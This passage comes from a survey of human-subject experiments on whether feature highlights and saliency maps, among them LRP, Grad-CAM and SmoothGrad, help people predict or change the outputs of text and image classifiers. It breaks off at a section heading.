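The participants who were best at changing BERT's output were no better than the control group at guessing it. This may be partly because guesses are a cruder measure. A guess is either right or wrong, while an edit can lower the confidence by any amount, so measuring edits can detect a smaller effect with the same number of participants. But this cannot explain the whole gap. The interval for the cue-word group's guesses excludes an average gain of more than 3.6 points, and even if all the learning came late in the session, the group's final gain was probably well below 10 points.

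The two tasks require different knowledge. Suppose a linear detector adds up the weights of all the words in a review and labels it fake if the total is positive. A participant has learned that "my" adds 0.8. The fake reviews that Ott and colleagues collected were 116 words long on average, so this participant knows one weight out of about a hundred, which hardly helps to predict whether the total is positive.

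Now the participant learns that the label is "fake" and has to lower the detector's confidence. Deleting "my" reduces the total by 0.8 whatever the other words add up to. If the total was +1.0, it falls to +0.2 and the confidence drops from 73% to 55%. If the total was +4.0, the confidence still falls, but only from 98% to 96%. Arora and colleagues added the editing task because they expected that people might learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how all the words combine.

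A few cues may not be enough to predict the output of the linear classifier described earlier, as a genuine review printed by Ott and colleagues shows. The reviewer has stayed at many hotels "for both business and pleasure" and recommends this one to "business travellers and couples". The review contains "I" twice and "business" twice, and both words were among the classifier's strongest signs of a fake. It also contains "location" and "the hotel", which were among the strongest signs of a genuine review. Someone who counted these cues would answer "fake", but the classifier's output depends on their exact weights and on every other word in the review.

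If a review contains none of the 40 cue words, the list doesn't help participants predict BERT's output, but they can still use it to edit the review by inserting a word that counts towards the other label. About 18% of the insertions that the cue-word group made in the test phase included a word from the list.

Editors could also see BERT's confidence throughout the test, so if one word had no effect, they could try another. The control group had the same feedback, so feedback alone does not explain the 14.3 points, but a list of 40 promising words makes trial and error much more efficient. Participants may have succeeded by working through the words they remembered, without knowing which would matter in a particular review. They also took part from their own computers and could have written the list down.

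Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks for future experiments because results on these tasks differ between explanations when participants' guesses do not. The 14.3-point gain shows that people can apply useful information about BERT to new reviews when they can no longer see the explanation. However, this information may not have had to come from an explanation of BERT. BERT learned from the same reviews that Ott and colleagues had analysed, and a list of the words that most often distinguish fakes in those reviews might have worked equally well, but no group received one.

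Influencing a model can be harder than predicting its output. In a test of a different kind of explanation, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that users correctly answered 84.1% of questions about the model's output and 75.0% of questions about how to change it. Rawshan and colleagues found the same pattern, although raw success rates on the two tasks are hard to compare.

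Which skill matters depends on the person's goal. The cue words would be valuable to a hotel guest whose honest review BERT has labelled fake, because the guest already knows the output and wants to change it. They would be equally valuable to someone paid to write fake reviews. A moderator deciding which kinds of review to leave to BERT needs to predict its outputs, and none of the highlights in this experiment reliably helped people do that.

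## Saliency maps and predicting what an image model will answer

A saliency map for a photo is harder to apply to new cases than highlighted words in a text. A reader who sees "Chicago" highlighted in one hotel review can look for the same word in the next, but a highlighted patch of a photo never appears again, so viewers have to decide what it shows (a leg, an edge, dark fur) and look for something like it in a new photo. Three experiments from 2018 to 2020 tested whether maps help people predict an image model's answers. Maps produced a small gain when people predicted whether a network would recognise cats and horses, and no detectable gain when they predicted how a model would answer questions about pictures. When people had to guess which wrong label a classifier had given, maps lowered their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

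### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for the cats and horses. LRP starts with the network's score for one class, such as "horse", and works backwards. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the inputs from the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

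The version that Alqaraawi's team chose gives positive contributions a weight of 2 and negative ones a weight of 1. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and its three inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2. The two positive inputs divide 2 between them in proportion to their contributions, so they get 1.5 and 0.5. The negative input gets −1. The three shares add up to 1, the unit's original relevance. Software then draws pixels with positive relevance in red and those with negative relevance in blue.

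One such map, for a photo the network correctly labelled "train", was red along the rails below the train, so the network may have learned to recognise trains partly by their rails. The map for another photo, which the network wrongly labelled "train", was red along edges that resembled rails. Someone who had seen both maps might expect the network to label a photo of an empty track "train" as well.

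### Will the network recognise the cat?

Alqaraawi and colleagues took VGG16, a network design from 2014, and trained it further to label photos with any of 20 classes of object. The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1 and assigns the label if the score is above that class's threshold. The team did not train it to the highest accuracy then possible, because they wanted to study its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

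The 64 participants took part online and had technical backgrounds. Each answered 14 questions, seven about cats and seven about horses. For each question, they saw a new photo and predicted whether the network would recognise the animal in it. Above the photo were 12 example photos that were similar to it, according to the network. The network had labelled six of these correctly, missed the animal in three, and wrongly labelled three as containing it.

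All participants saw the same examples and outcomes, but only half saw an LRP map beside each example. Half of those with maps and half of those without also saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores, which made four groups of 16. Nobody saw a map of the new photo, so participants could not read the answer off the display.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (F(1,60) = 4.19, p = .045). The 5.6-point difference has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 11.1 and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14 questions. The bar charts had no significant effect (p = .169), and there was no sign that maps worked better with the charts than without (p = .807).

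The published percentages also imply where the gain came from:

| What the network did | Photos | Right with maps | Right without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled the animal correctly | 6 | 80% | 79% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 44% | 30% |
| Gave the label by mistake | 4 | 49% | 45% |
| All | 14 | 60.7% | 55.1% |

The participants with maps gave 25 more correct answers in total, 18 of them on the four photos in which the network had missed the animal. The p-value of .045 accounts for differences between people but treats the 14 photos as fixed. It is therefore weak evidence that maps would help with other photos, especially since most of the gain came from only four photos. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about each type of outcome, because they did not fully balance the order of the questions and included no photos in which the network correctly did not apply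 the label.

That omission also makes the overall accuracy look worse. The network had assigned the label in ten of the 14 photos, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right 71% of the time, more often than either group. The gain does not come from answering "yes" more often, which could have raised accuracy without any better understanding. The same percentages imply that participants with maps answered "yes" slightly less often, in 64% of cases compared with 67%.

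The team also chose photos with intermediate scores, because participants in pilot tests could easily predict the network's output for photos with high scores and could hardly predict it for photos near the threshold. As in a balanced test, accuracy on these photos is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use.

### Noticing a feature without predicting the output

For every photo, participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into features a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, and general properties, such as colour, background and image quality. The first kind made up 83.9% of the answers from participants with maps and 54.6% of the answers from those without (F(1,58) = 23.4, p < .01). On horse photos, participants with maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline far more often than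 those without.

The maps changed what people paid attention to much more than how accurately they predicted the model's answers. Whether people saw the maps accounted for about 30% of the variation in the kinds of feature they named, but only 6% in accuracy. Confidence hardly differed between the groups, and participants were typically "slightly confident".

Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that maps helped participants learn about features the network is sensitive to. This goes a little beyond their measure, which counted any feature a map could highlight, whether or not the network relied on it. Someone who saw legs highlighted in red on a map and wrote "legs" would raise the percentage even if the map was wrong. But even if every feature participants named did matter to the network, they might still have predicted its output badly for several reasons.

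The most basic reason is that, as with the cue words in the hotel reviews, knowing whether a feature counts for or against a label isn't enough to predict the output. Suppose the threshold for "horse" is 0.5 and tall grass hides a horse's legs in a new photo. The maps of other horses don't show whether the score will fall from 0.9 to 0.7, which keeps the label, or from 0.6 to 0.4, which loses it. They also don't show whether a clearly visible head can make up for the missing legs.

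Some causes also have no specific location in the image. If the network misses a black cat because the whole photo is dark, highlighting particular pixels can't show that, just as highlighting patches couldn't show the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example. Participants with maps mentioned colour and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that the maps may have drawn attention away from properties that mattered, but their experiment did not establish which properties caused the mistakes.

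The maps were least informative when the network had missed the animal. They usually highlighted very little, because there was little evidence for the class. A participant could see that the network had found no cat, but the map didn't show what the network would have needed in order to find one.

Finally, people expected too much of the network. Across all groups, 67.3% of answers implied that it would be right, although it was right about only 42.9% of these photos. *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment and three others, suggests that participants may have asked themselves whether they could recognise a cat, which is easier to answer than whether the network would. A map that highlights ears does little to correct this habit and may even encourage it, since anyone who can see a cat can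 usually see its ears.

In a later experiment, reported in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 people maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly trace edges. Participants with guided backpropagation named more features than those with LIME, but participants with Grad-CAM did best at tasks such as estimating the classifier's accuracy. Kares and colleagues left the feature counts out of their main results, partly because noticing more features need not mean understanding the classifier better. The experiment had no group without maps, so it does not show whether any of the three methods was better than no map.

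### Two earlier experiments with the same method

The published gain of 5.6 points came from the third in a series of experiments with LRP maps. Alqaraawi's thesis also describes the first two, and neither found a significant gain.

In the pilot, 20 people used an interactive browser to explore a large set of photos and the network's outputs, then predicted its output for ten new photos of horses and monitors. People with saliency maps were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for those without. This was a weak test because people explored the photos in very different ways and some of those with maps soon ignored them.

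The next experiment had 64 participants and was much closer to the published one. Each participant predicted the output for 12 photos of cats, horses, cars and buses after seeing a fixed set of examples. The half who were given photos with high scores averaged 9.15 correct answers out of 12, and the half who were given photos with medium scores averaged 6.47. Saliency maps did not significantly improve accuracy in either group, and participants with maps did slightly worse on the medium-score photos.

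Maps still affected the reasons people gave. Participants with maps justified 101 of their 151 correct answers on high-score photos by mentioning a feature that a map could highlight, compared with 59 of 143 for participants without maps. Maps thus changed what people noticed in both of the larger experiments but improved accuracy in only one.

On some photos, noticing the right feature did seem to help. The maps for horses tended to highlight legs, and one test photo had no horse's legs in view. Twelve participants with maps correctly predicted that the network would not recognise a horse, and gave the missing legs as their reason. Four participants without maps wrongly predicted that it would, because they could see the face. Maps can evidently help when one feature decides the outcome and its absence is easy to see.

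For the published experiment, the team made two changes that could have made the maps more useful. They chose examples that looked similar to the test photo, and they asked for the names of features, which made participants think about what the maps showed. These changes may have caused the gain, but it may also be luck, because three experiments on a method with no effect have about a 14% chance of producing at least one result below p = .05. A small benefit from LRP maps is plausible, but one barely significant result after two nonsignificant ones does not establish it.

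### Feedback and maps for a model that answers questions

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared maps with the much simpler aid of telling people what the model had answered. The model, published in 2016, did visual question answering (VQA). It took a photo and a question such as "What color is the umbrella?" and chose one of 1,000 possible answers.

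Each crowd worker either predicted whether the model would answer correctly or picked the exact answer it would give from the list of 1,000. Each worker was given a single question asked about 100 photos, 50 in a training phase and 50 in a test phase. Workers who received feedback learned after each training photo whether the model had been right, or what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test.

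| Method of prediction | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 58.3% (always "right") | 31.4% (the model's commonest answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback on 50 photos raised accuracy by 13 points on one task and 30 on the other. Some of the 30-point gain must come from learning the model's vocabulary. A worker who sees a clock might answer "What time is it?" with "3:15", but the model gives answers like "daytime". A worker who always guessed the model's most common answer to each question would have been right 31% of the time, so the remaining 20 points of the gain suggest that people also learned how the answer depends on the photo. For example, they could discover that when asked about the colour of a small object, the model tends to name the dominant colour in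 the picture, even if the object isn't there.

Other workers also saw an attention map showing how much weight the model gave to each region of the photo and each word of the question, a Grad-CAM map for the model's most confident answer, or a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. These explanations were visible in both phases, so workers could consult one for the photo they were judging. This is an easier test than the one with cats and horses. The Grad-CAM map could also leak information about the answer that workers had to predict, because it is derived from that answer.

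None of the explanations significantly improved on feedback alone in either task. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried showing explanations only during testing, to workers who had received no feedback, and only during training, alongside feedback. Neither produced a significant gain.

These null results are compatible with a small benefit. The experiment had 280 workers, spread over two tasks with at least five conditions each, so the average condition had no more than 28 people. Those people were further divided among seven questions. A gain from maps as large as the one from feedback would probably have shown up, but a gain of 5 or 6 points, like the one Alqaraawi's team found, could easily have been missed.

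The maps did contain information about the model's failures. Chandrasekaran's team trained small neural networks to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A network given the question and the Grad-CAM map was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one given the question and a description of the photo. These networks learned from two thirds of a large public dataset, while the workers had 50 photos, which may have been too few for a person to notice the same patterns.

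The researchers called the model Vicki, and one worker who had seen explanations commented that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly". A model can attend to the umbrella and still get its colour wrong. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not really there.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports a more favourable result with a different VQA system. In cases where the system answered wrongly, explanations made people better at predicting whether it would be right. This is useful if people recognised the failures, but explanations that only made them more sceptical would produce the same improvement. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires checking whether people also became more likely to doubt the system's correct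 answers.

### An edge detector that also seemed to help

Alqaraawi later ran an experiment in which people saw the map of the test photo, as in the VQA tasks. The 144 participants were in six groups, and each group saw a different kind of map. Participants first guessed which of five bands, from very low to very high, the network's score for a photo fell into, then guessed again with the map beside the photo. Across the groups, accuracy rose from 17% without maps to about 30% with them. Random guessing would give 20%.

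One of the six groups saw the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photo and has no connection to the network. This group's accuracy also rose significantly, so at least some of the improvement must have come from something other than information about the network, such as taking a second look at the photo. Without the edge detector, the experiment would have seemed to show that every method works.

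LRP maps, and maps made by covering parts of the photo, raised accuracy significantly more than the edge detector did, probably because they leaked the score. LRP preserves the total score as it works back to the pixels, so photos with high scores get redder maps and those with low scores get bluer ones. Participants could judge the score from the overall colour without considering which parts of the animal were highlighted. Grad-CAM rescales its maps, which removes this clue, and it did no better than the edge detector in this task.

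Participants also had to say which part of the animal would lower the score most if they covered it. This comes closer to testing whether people can use a map to predict how the network would respond to a change. The only maps that beat the edge detector were ones that Alqaraawi had made by covering each part of the animal and colouring it by the resulting change in the score, so they came close to showing participants the answer. The other maps could mislead. In some photos, participants predicted that covering a highlighted part, such as the cat's eyes, would lower the score, but the network's output didn't change, apparently because the rest of the cat was enough to produce it.

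### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested saliency maps only on photos that a classifier had mislabeled. Crowd workers saw a photo with its correct label, learned that the classifier had got it wrong, and chose the classifier's label from five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The other four options were random picks from the classifier's 1,000 labels.

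Some workers also saw five maps of the photo. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the photo. The other three came from a method that looks for a small part of the photo sufficient to preserve the classifier's output. These maps blacked out all but the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the photo.

Shen and Huang ran the test twice, and the maps lowered accuracy both times. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them (p < .05). In the second, it was 73% without maps and 63% with them (p < .01).

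Each experiment has a weakness that the other mostly avoids. The first used a different set of 100 photos for each condition, so the photos shown with maps might have been harder, but most of the workers took part in both conditions. The second used the same 200 photos in both conditions but different workers, 42 with maps and 63 without. The workers who saw maps might have been less careful, and the statistical test did not account for differences between workers. It is less likely that the photos were harder in one experiment, the workers were less careful in the other, and these two problems produced losses of nearly the same size.

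Shen and Huang also sorted the photos by the probable cause of the mistake:

| Probable cause | Experiment 1, without maps | Experiment 1, with maps | Experiment 2, without maps | Experiment 2, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the object resembles something else | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| The label fits another object in the photo | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| The whole object resembles something else | 87% | 71% | 84% | 66% |
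| The background suggests the label | 75% | 54% | 59% | 41% |
| The "correct" label is itself wrong | 78% | 71% | 77% | 67% |

In the second experiment, nearly all of the overall loss came from the 112 of 200 photos that showed objects resembling something else. Workers without maps did very well on these. Suppose the classifier has labelled a photo of a wolf "husky", and the other options are "teapot", "violin", "canoe" and "lampshade". A worker without maps can easily pick "husky" by looking at the whole animal. A worker who instead studies five maps, three of them mostly black, may be distracted by details such as a pointed patch in the upper left.

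This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not record how workers reached their answers. Shen and Huang suggest other explanations, including that the maps were inaccurate, that heatmaps are a poor format, and that these methods may work badly on photos the classifier gets wrong. They also note that showing five maps together may have made each less useful. Workers earned five cents per photo, which gave them little reason to study the maps closely.

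In both experiments, workers were right more often with maps for two kinds of mistake, those based on one part of an object and those in which the label fitted another object in the photo, although none of these differences was significant. In both cases a map can point to the part or object that led to the label, which the photo alone does not do. In one example, a restaurant had a dome that looked like the canopy of a rickshaw. A map that marks the dome gives a worker a reason to consider "rickshaw", which few people would otherwise associate with a restaurant. The second experiment had only 64 photos of these two kinds, too few to confirm a benefit of 3 to 5 points.

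## Saliency maps on three image datasets

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested a single method on a handful of photos, and Shen and Huang showed people maps only for a classifier's mistakes. Their results leave open whether saliency maps in general rarely teach people much about an image model, or whether this is true only of some methods and models. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods on three classification problems. The best maps raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points on one problem, but no map helped on another.

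### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Each problem had two classes and represented a different use for explanations. The first use was finding a bias. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained a classifier on photos of huskies and wolves to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal, and then asked people whether they trusted it. Colin and colleagues trained the same type of network on similar photos, but asked people to predict its output.

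The second use was learning a strategy that people do not already know. The classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae. The researchers chose families that people cannot tell apart by overall leaf shape, so participants had to notice finer details such as the veins or the edge.

The third was understanding the failures of an accurate model. The classifier was ResNet50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The two classes were kit fox and red fox, which the network often confuses.

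The classifier was wrong on half of the husky and fox photos in the experiment, so recognising the animals did not help people predict its output.

### Five examples, then seven guesses

Each participant worked on one problem and saw at most one kind of map. In each of three sessions, the participant studied five photos with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new photos shown without maps. The five examples stayed available during the test, along with their outputs and any maps, so participants did not have to rely on memory, as those in Hase and Bansal's experiment did. Participants never saw the true labels.

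For each problem, one group saw no maps, and six groups each saw maps from a different method: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, or gradient × input. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the photo and records how far the class score falls at each position. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The eighth group saw a control map, which marks the parts of a photo that tend to draw people's attention, without using the classifier.

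The paper's headline figure of 1,150 participants counts everyone recruited. The analysis covers 723 of them, or about 30 people per group.

### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad is meant to remove the noise from plain gradient maps. In a deep network, the gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical photos. Suppose the classifier's score depends on the brightness x of one pixel as x + 0.1 sin(50x). The score rises by about 1 for each unit of brightness, with small ripples. But its gradient is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which swings between −4 and 6. A plain gradient map could give this pixel any saliency value in that range, depending on the exact value of x.

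SmoothGrad makes m copies of the photo, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/m) × Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ),

where f is the class score and εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Colin and colleagues used 80 copies and σ = 0.2. In the example, noise of that size spreads the copies over many ripples, so the swings mostly cancel out. The average comes to about 1, with a typical error of 0.4.

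### The utility score

To compare methods, Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy of people who studied maps by the accuracy of people who did not:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x)).

In this formula, f(x) is the classifier's label for a new photo x, and ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the guess of someone who studied K examples with maps. The baseline ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the guess of someone who studied the same examples without maps. A score above 1 means people with maps did better.

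On the husky photos, the Grad-CAM group was right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for the group without maps. Dividing the first group's accuracy by the second's gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall utility is the area under the curve of these ratios, and here their plain average matches the published value of 1.34.

The score is hard to compare across problems because it is a ratio. People without maps were right 62% of the time on huskies and 75% on leaves, so a perfect explanation would score 1.62 on huskies but only 1.33 on leaves. SmoothGrad cut people's mistakes by more on leaves (40%) than on huskies (32%), even though its score was lower on leaves (1.13, compared with 1.20 on huskies).

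### Where the maps helped

The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three sessions, with the published utility in brackets. An asterisk marks groups that did significantly better than the group without maps, after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Map shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
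| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20)* | 85.0% (1.13)* | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11)* | 58.7% (0.98) |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13)* | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |

Grad-CAM's gain on the husky photos is among the largest in the experiments that hid the explanations during the test, and most of it appeared after only five examples. The classifier presumably followed a rule close to "snow means wolf". People tend to study the wolf in a photo, but a map that highlights the snow lets them see immediately that it matters. They can then apply the rule to a new photo without a map. Alqaraawi's participants had similar success with the horse whose legs were out of view, where a single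 visible feature also determined the answer.

The gains on leaves were smaller, between 4 and 10 points. The order of the five best methods means little because only 2.4 points separate the first from the fifth. With about 30 people answering 21 questions each, the difference between two groups has a 95% interval of at least ±4 points.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six methods. It was the only one that did significantly better than no map on two of the three problems, so it is arguably the most consistent. But Grad-CAM's average accuracy over the three problems was slightly higher (72.9% against 71.5%), because it was 8.5 points ahead on huskies and only about 2 points behind on each of the others. The reported tests compare each method only with no map, so they can't show that SmoothGrad is better than the other methods.

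The plain gradient was among the worst methods on huskies and among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the features the classifier uses. A plain gradient map breaks a large feature, such as a stretch of snow, into scattered specks that are hard to recognise as one thing. SmoothGrad joins the specks together. The specks do less harm when the features are thin, like a leaf's veins, while the broad blobs of Grad-CAM and occlusion cover too much to single out the veins.

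The researchers write that people seemed to need more time to learn from the two coarse methods. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the leaf data support it only weakly. After the first five leaves, the Grad-CAM group was already right 81.9% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the plain gradient group. Only the occlusion group started noticeably lower, at 78.8%.

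On foxes, five of the six map groups did worse than the group without maps, and the sixth did no better. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (F(7,233) = 1.26, p > .05). The interval for each method is at least ±5 points, so one of them could still help slightly. But the six methods averaged 3 points below the group without maps, which would be surprising if maps generally helped.

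### What the design rules out

Leakage cannot explain the gains, because the maps appeared only beside examples whose outputs participants could already see. To do better on a new photo, participants had to learn something from those examples that also applied to it.

Practice cannot explain the differences between groups either, because each group had different people and everyone went through the same three rounds. Hase and Bansal's participants repeated the same test after seeing explanations, and Colin and colleagues criticise that design because practice could have improved the second score.

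The control map tests whether any heatmap makes people pay closer attention, as the edge detector apparently did in Alqaraawi's later experiment. The control group scored 3 points lower than the group without maps on huskies, nearly 2 points higher on leaves and about 4 points lower on foxes, so the large gains did not come from merely showing people a heatmap. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, and on leaves the control group did better.

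The control map was probably not a neutral baseline on the husky photos. It marks whatever catches the eye, which tends to be the animal, and people needed to stop looking at the animal. The comparison with no map is therefore safer.

These results don't show that people needed a separate map for every photo. Someone who studied the same 15 examples with the advice "look at the background" might have done as well as the Grad-CAM group. The maps did give people that information without anyone having to discover it first, which is the point of using them to find a bias. But we can't tell from the experiment how much the maps conveyed beyond that advice.

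The participants were also unusually careful. Before the main task, they learned to infer a classifier's rule from a map by practising on photos of cats, and the researchers excluded anyone who got a practice question wrong. The researchers also excluded people who failed a quiz on the instructions or could not give the output for an example still on the screen. That last check came after people had joined their groups, so if some maps made people more likely to fail it, the remaining groups would differ slightly in ability.

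### Faithful maps and useful maps

Because experiments like this are expensive, researchers usually judge saliency maps by computed scores, most often ones that measure faithfulness. A deletion score works much as it does for text. A program removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, and the faster the class score falls, the better the map is supposed to be.

Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores did not predict which maps helped people, and two other faithfulness scores did no better. The fox maps were about as faithful as the others. Some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves had the best deletion scores, and the overall relationship between faithfulness and usefulness was, if anything, slightly negative.

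Faithfulness alone is not enough to make an explanation useful. A complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. The data fall well short of supporting the stronger conclusion that pursuing faithfulness makes maps less useful. Each problem had only six methods, and a correlation among six points has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the .05 level. The methods also differ in many other ways, including how blurry their maps are. Isolating the effect of faithfulness requires an experiment that varies it and holds the rest constant, as Baer and colleagues later tried to do.

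The deletion score is itself flawed because it replaces the removed pixels with a fixed value, often black, and favours methods that use the same replacement internally. A poor correlation between this score and human accuracy may therefore be partly due to the score not measuring faithfulness well.

In Nguyen's 2018 experiment with film reviews, a similar deletion score ranked the methods in nearly the same order as people's accuracy did. The difference may be due to leakage, because Nguyen's workers could see the highlights while they guessed. When people can't see the explanation during the test, it must do more than identify the evidence for one output to help them predict the classifier.

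### Complexity, and what a map marks

Colin and colleagues then tried two measures more closely related to the viewer. The first was the complexity of the map, which they estimated from how well it compresses as a JPEG file. A map with a few smooth blobs compresses better than one with thousands of specks. Simpler maps were clearly more useful on huskies, where Grad-CAM's maps were the simplest and the most useful. The result on leaves was inconclusive, and the fox maps were no more complex than the rest, so complexity cannot explain why they failed. The husky result might not be due to simplicity either, since broad blobs also suit a classifier that relies on a broad background.

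The second measure concerns the difference between which part of an image a classifier uses and which features of that part matter. A map may show that the classifier relies on a fox's ears, but not whether it relies on their width, their colour or the shape of their tips. Maps for huskies and wolves mark regions that look different, snow for one and grass for the other, but maps for two species of fox may all mark ears that look much the same.

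To test this idea, the researchers cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and computed how similar the patches from the two classes looked, using a standard measure of visual similarity. The scores ran from 0.24 to 0.31 on huskies, from 0.28 to 0.44 on leaves, and from 0.38 to 0.41 on foxes. Across the 18 combinations of method and problem, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 between similarity and utility. Among the six methods on huskies alone, it is −0.97. Judged by these correlations, similarity predicts utility much better than faithfulness does.

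Colin and colleagues also suggest that maps may stop being useful once the similarity passes a certain threshold, but their own leaf results count against this. Integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on leaves, slightly higher than any method's on foxes, yet it significantly improved people's predictions.

The fox problem is also the only one on which all the maps failed, and it differs from the other two in more than how alike the classes look. The group without maps was right 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% of the time in the three sessions, so people apparently learned nothing more after the first five examples. ResNet50's confusions between the two foxes may follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 photos. In that case, even an explanation that described the ears perfectly might have failed. Separating the effect of similar-looking classes from the lack of a simple rule would require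 testing several pairs of such classes, including some with a simple rule.

### Three rankings of the same maps

In one experiment, Kares and colleagues compared people's opinions of the maps, how well people performed, and a wider set of computed metrics. The participants had degrees in information or communication technology. In each of 12 trials, they saw three photos from one ImageNet class with their maps. They estimated how often ResNet50 classified that class correctly and predicted whether it would be right about six more photos.

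| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which it scored best (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between the groups, so users' ratings gave no reason to prefer any of the three methods. People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. They also made significantly fewer wrong predictions with it than with LIME, but the difference from guided backpropagation was not significant. The computed metrics favoured guided backpropagation, though not consistently. Guided backpropagation had the best deletion score, but Grad-CAM did best on insertion, which adds the marked pixels to a blurred photo and is supposed to measure the same property.

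Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was only 3 percentage points in both tasks, and differences in how the maps were displayed may explain some of it. Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photo, LIME maps showed the photo only faintly, and guided backpropagation maps did not show it at all, although the original photo was always just above the map. The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. If the classifier was right about more than 63% of the test photos, someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have beaten the average participant in every group.

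Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well on the metrics. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of these, better scores were associated with worse estimates. With Grad-CAM and LIME, for example, people made better estimates for classes whose maps varied more when the photo changed slightly, which researchers usually count as a defect.

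The p-values overstate the evidence for these associations. The data cover only 12 classes, and the analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes. If most people guess an accuracy of about 80% whatever they see, their estimates will be good for classes on which the classifier is about 80% accurate, and any metric that happens to be high for those classes will seem to predict human understanding.

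The best metrics were deletion and a measure of how much of the map falls on the object named by the label. The latter was associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. This may be partly because the instructions told participants that a map centred on the animal's distinctive features suggests a classifier that works well.

Kares and colleagues contrast this with a negative result that they attribute to Colin and colleagues, who did not test whether maps fall on the object. The result comes from *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). Its 320 lay participants saw a photo with the classifier's label and confidence, and some groups also saw a map. They then decided whether the label was right. This tests how accurate a person and a classifier are together, not how well the person can predict the classifier. Three measures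 of how well a map located the object had correlations of at most 0.22 with people's accuracy. Many participants judged the label correctly even when the map largely missed the object, presumably because they could see the object in the photo.

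## Experiments with explanations known to be correct

People may fail to predict a classifier from its attributions because the attributions are wrong. If a heatmap marks part of a photo that had no effect on the output, even a careful reader will learn something false. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped people, but the attribution methods they compared differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of faithfulness. Other researchers have tested this more directly by giving people explanations that were correct by design or wrong by a known amount.

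### How Grad-CAM can highlight an area the network ignores

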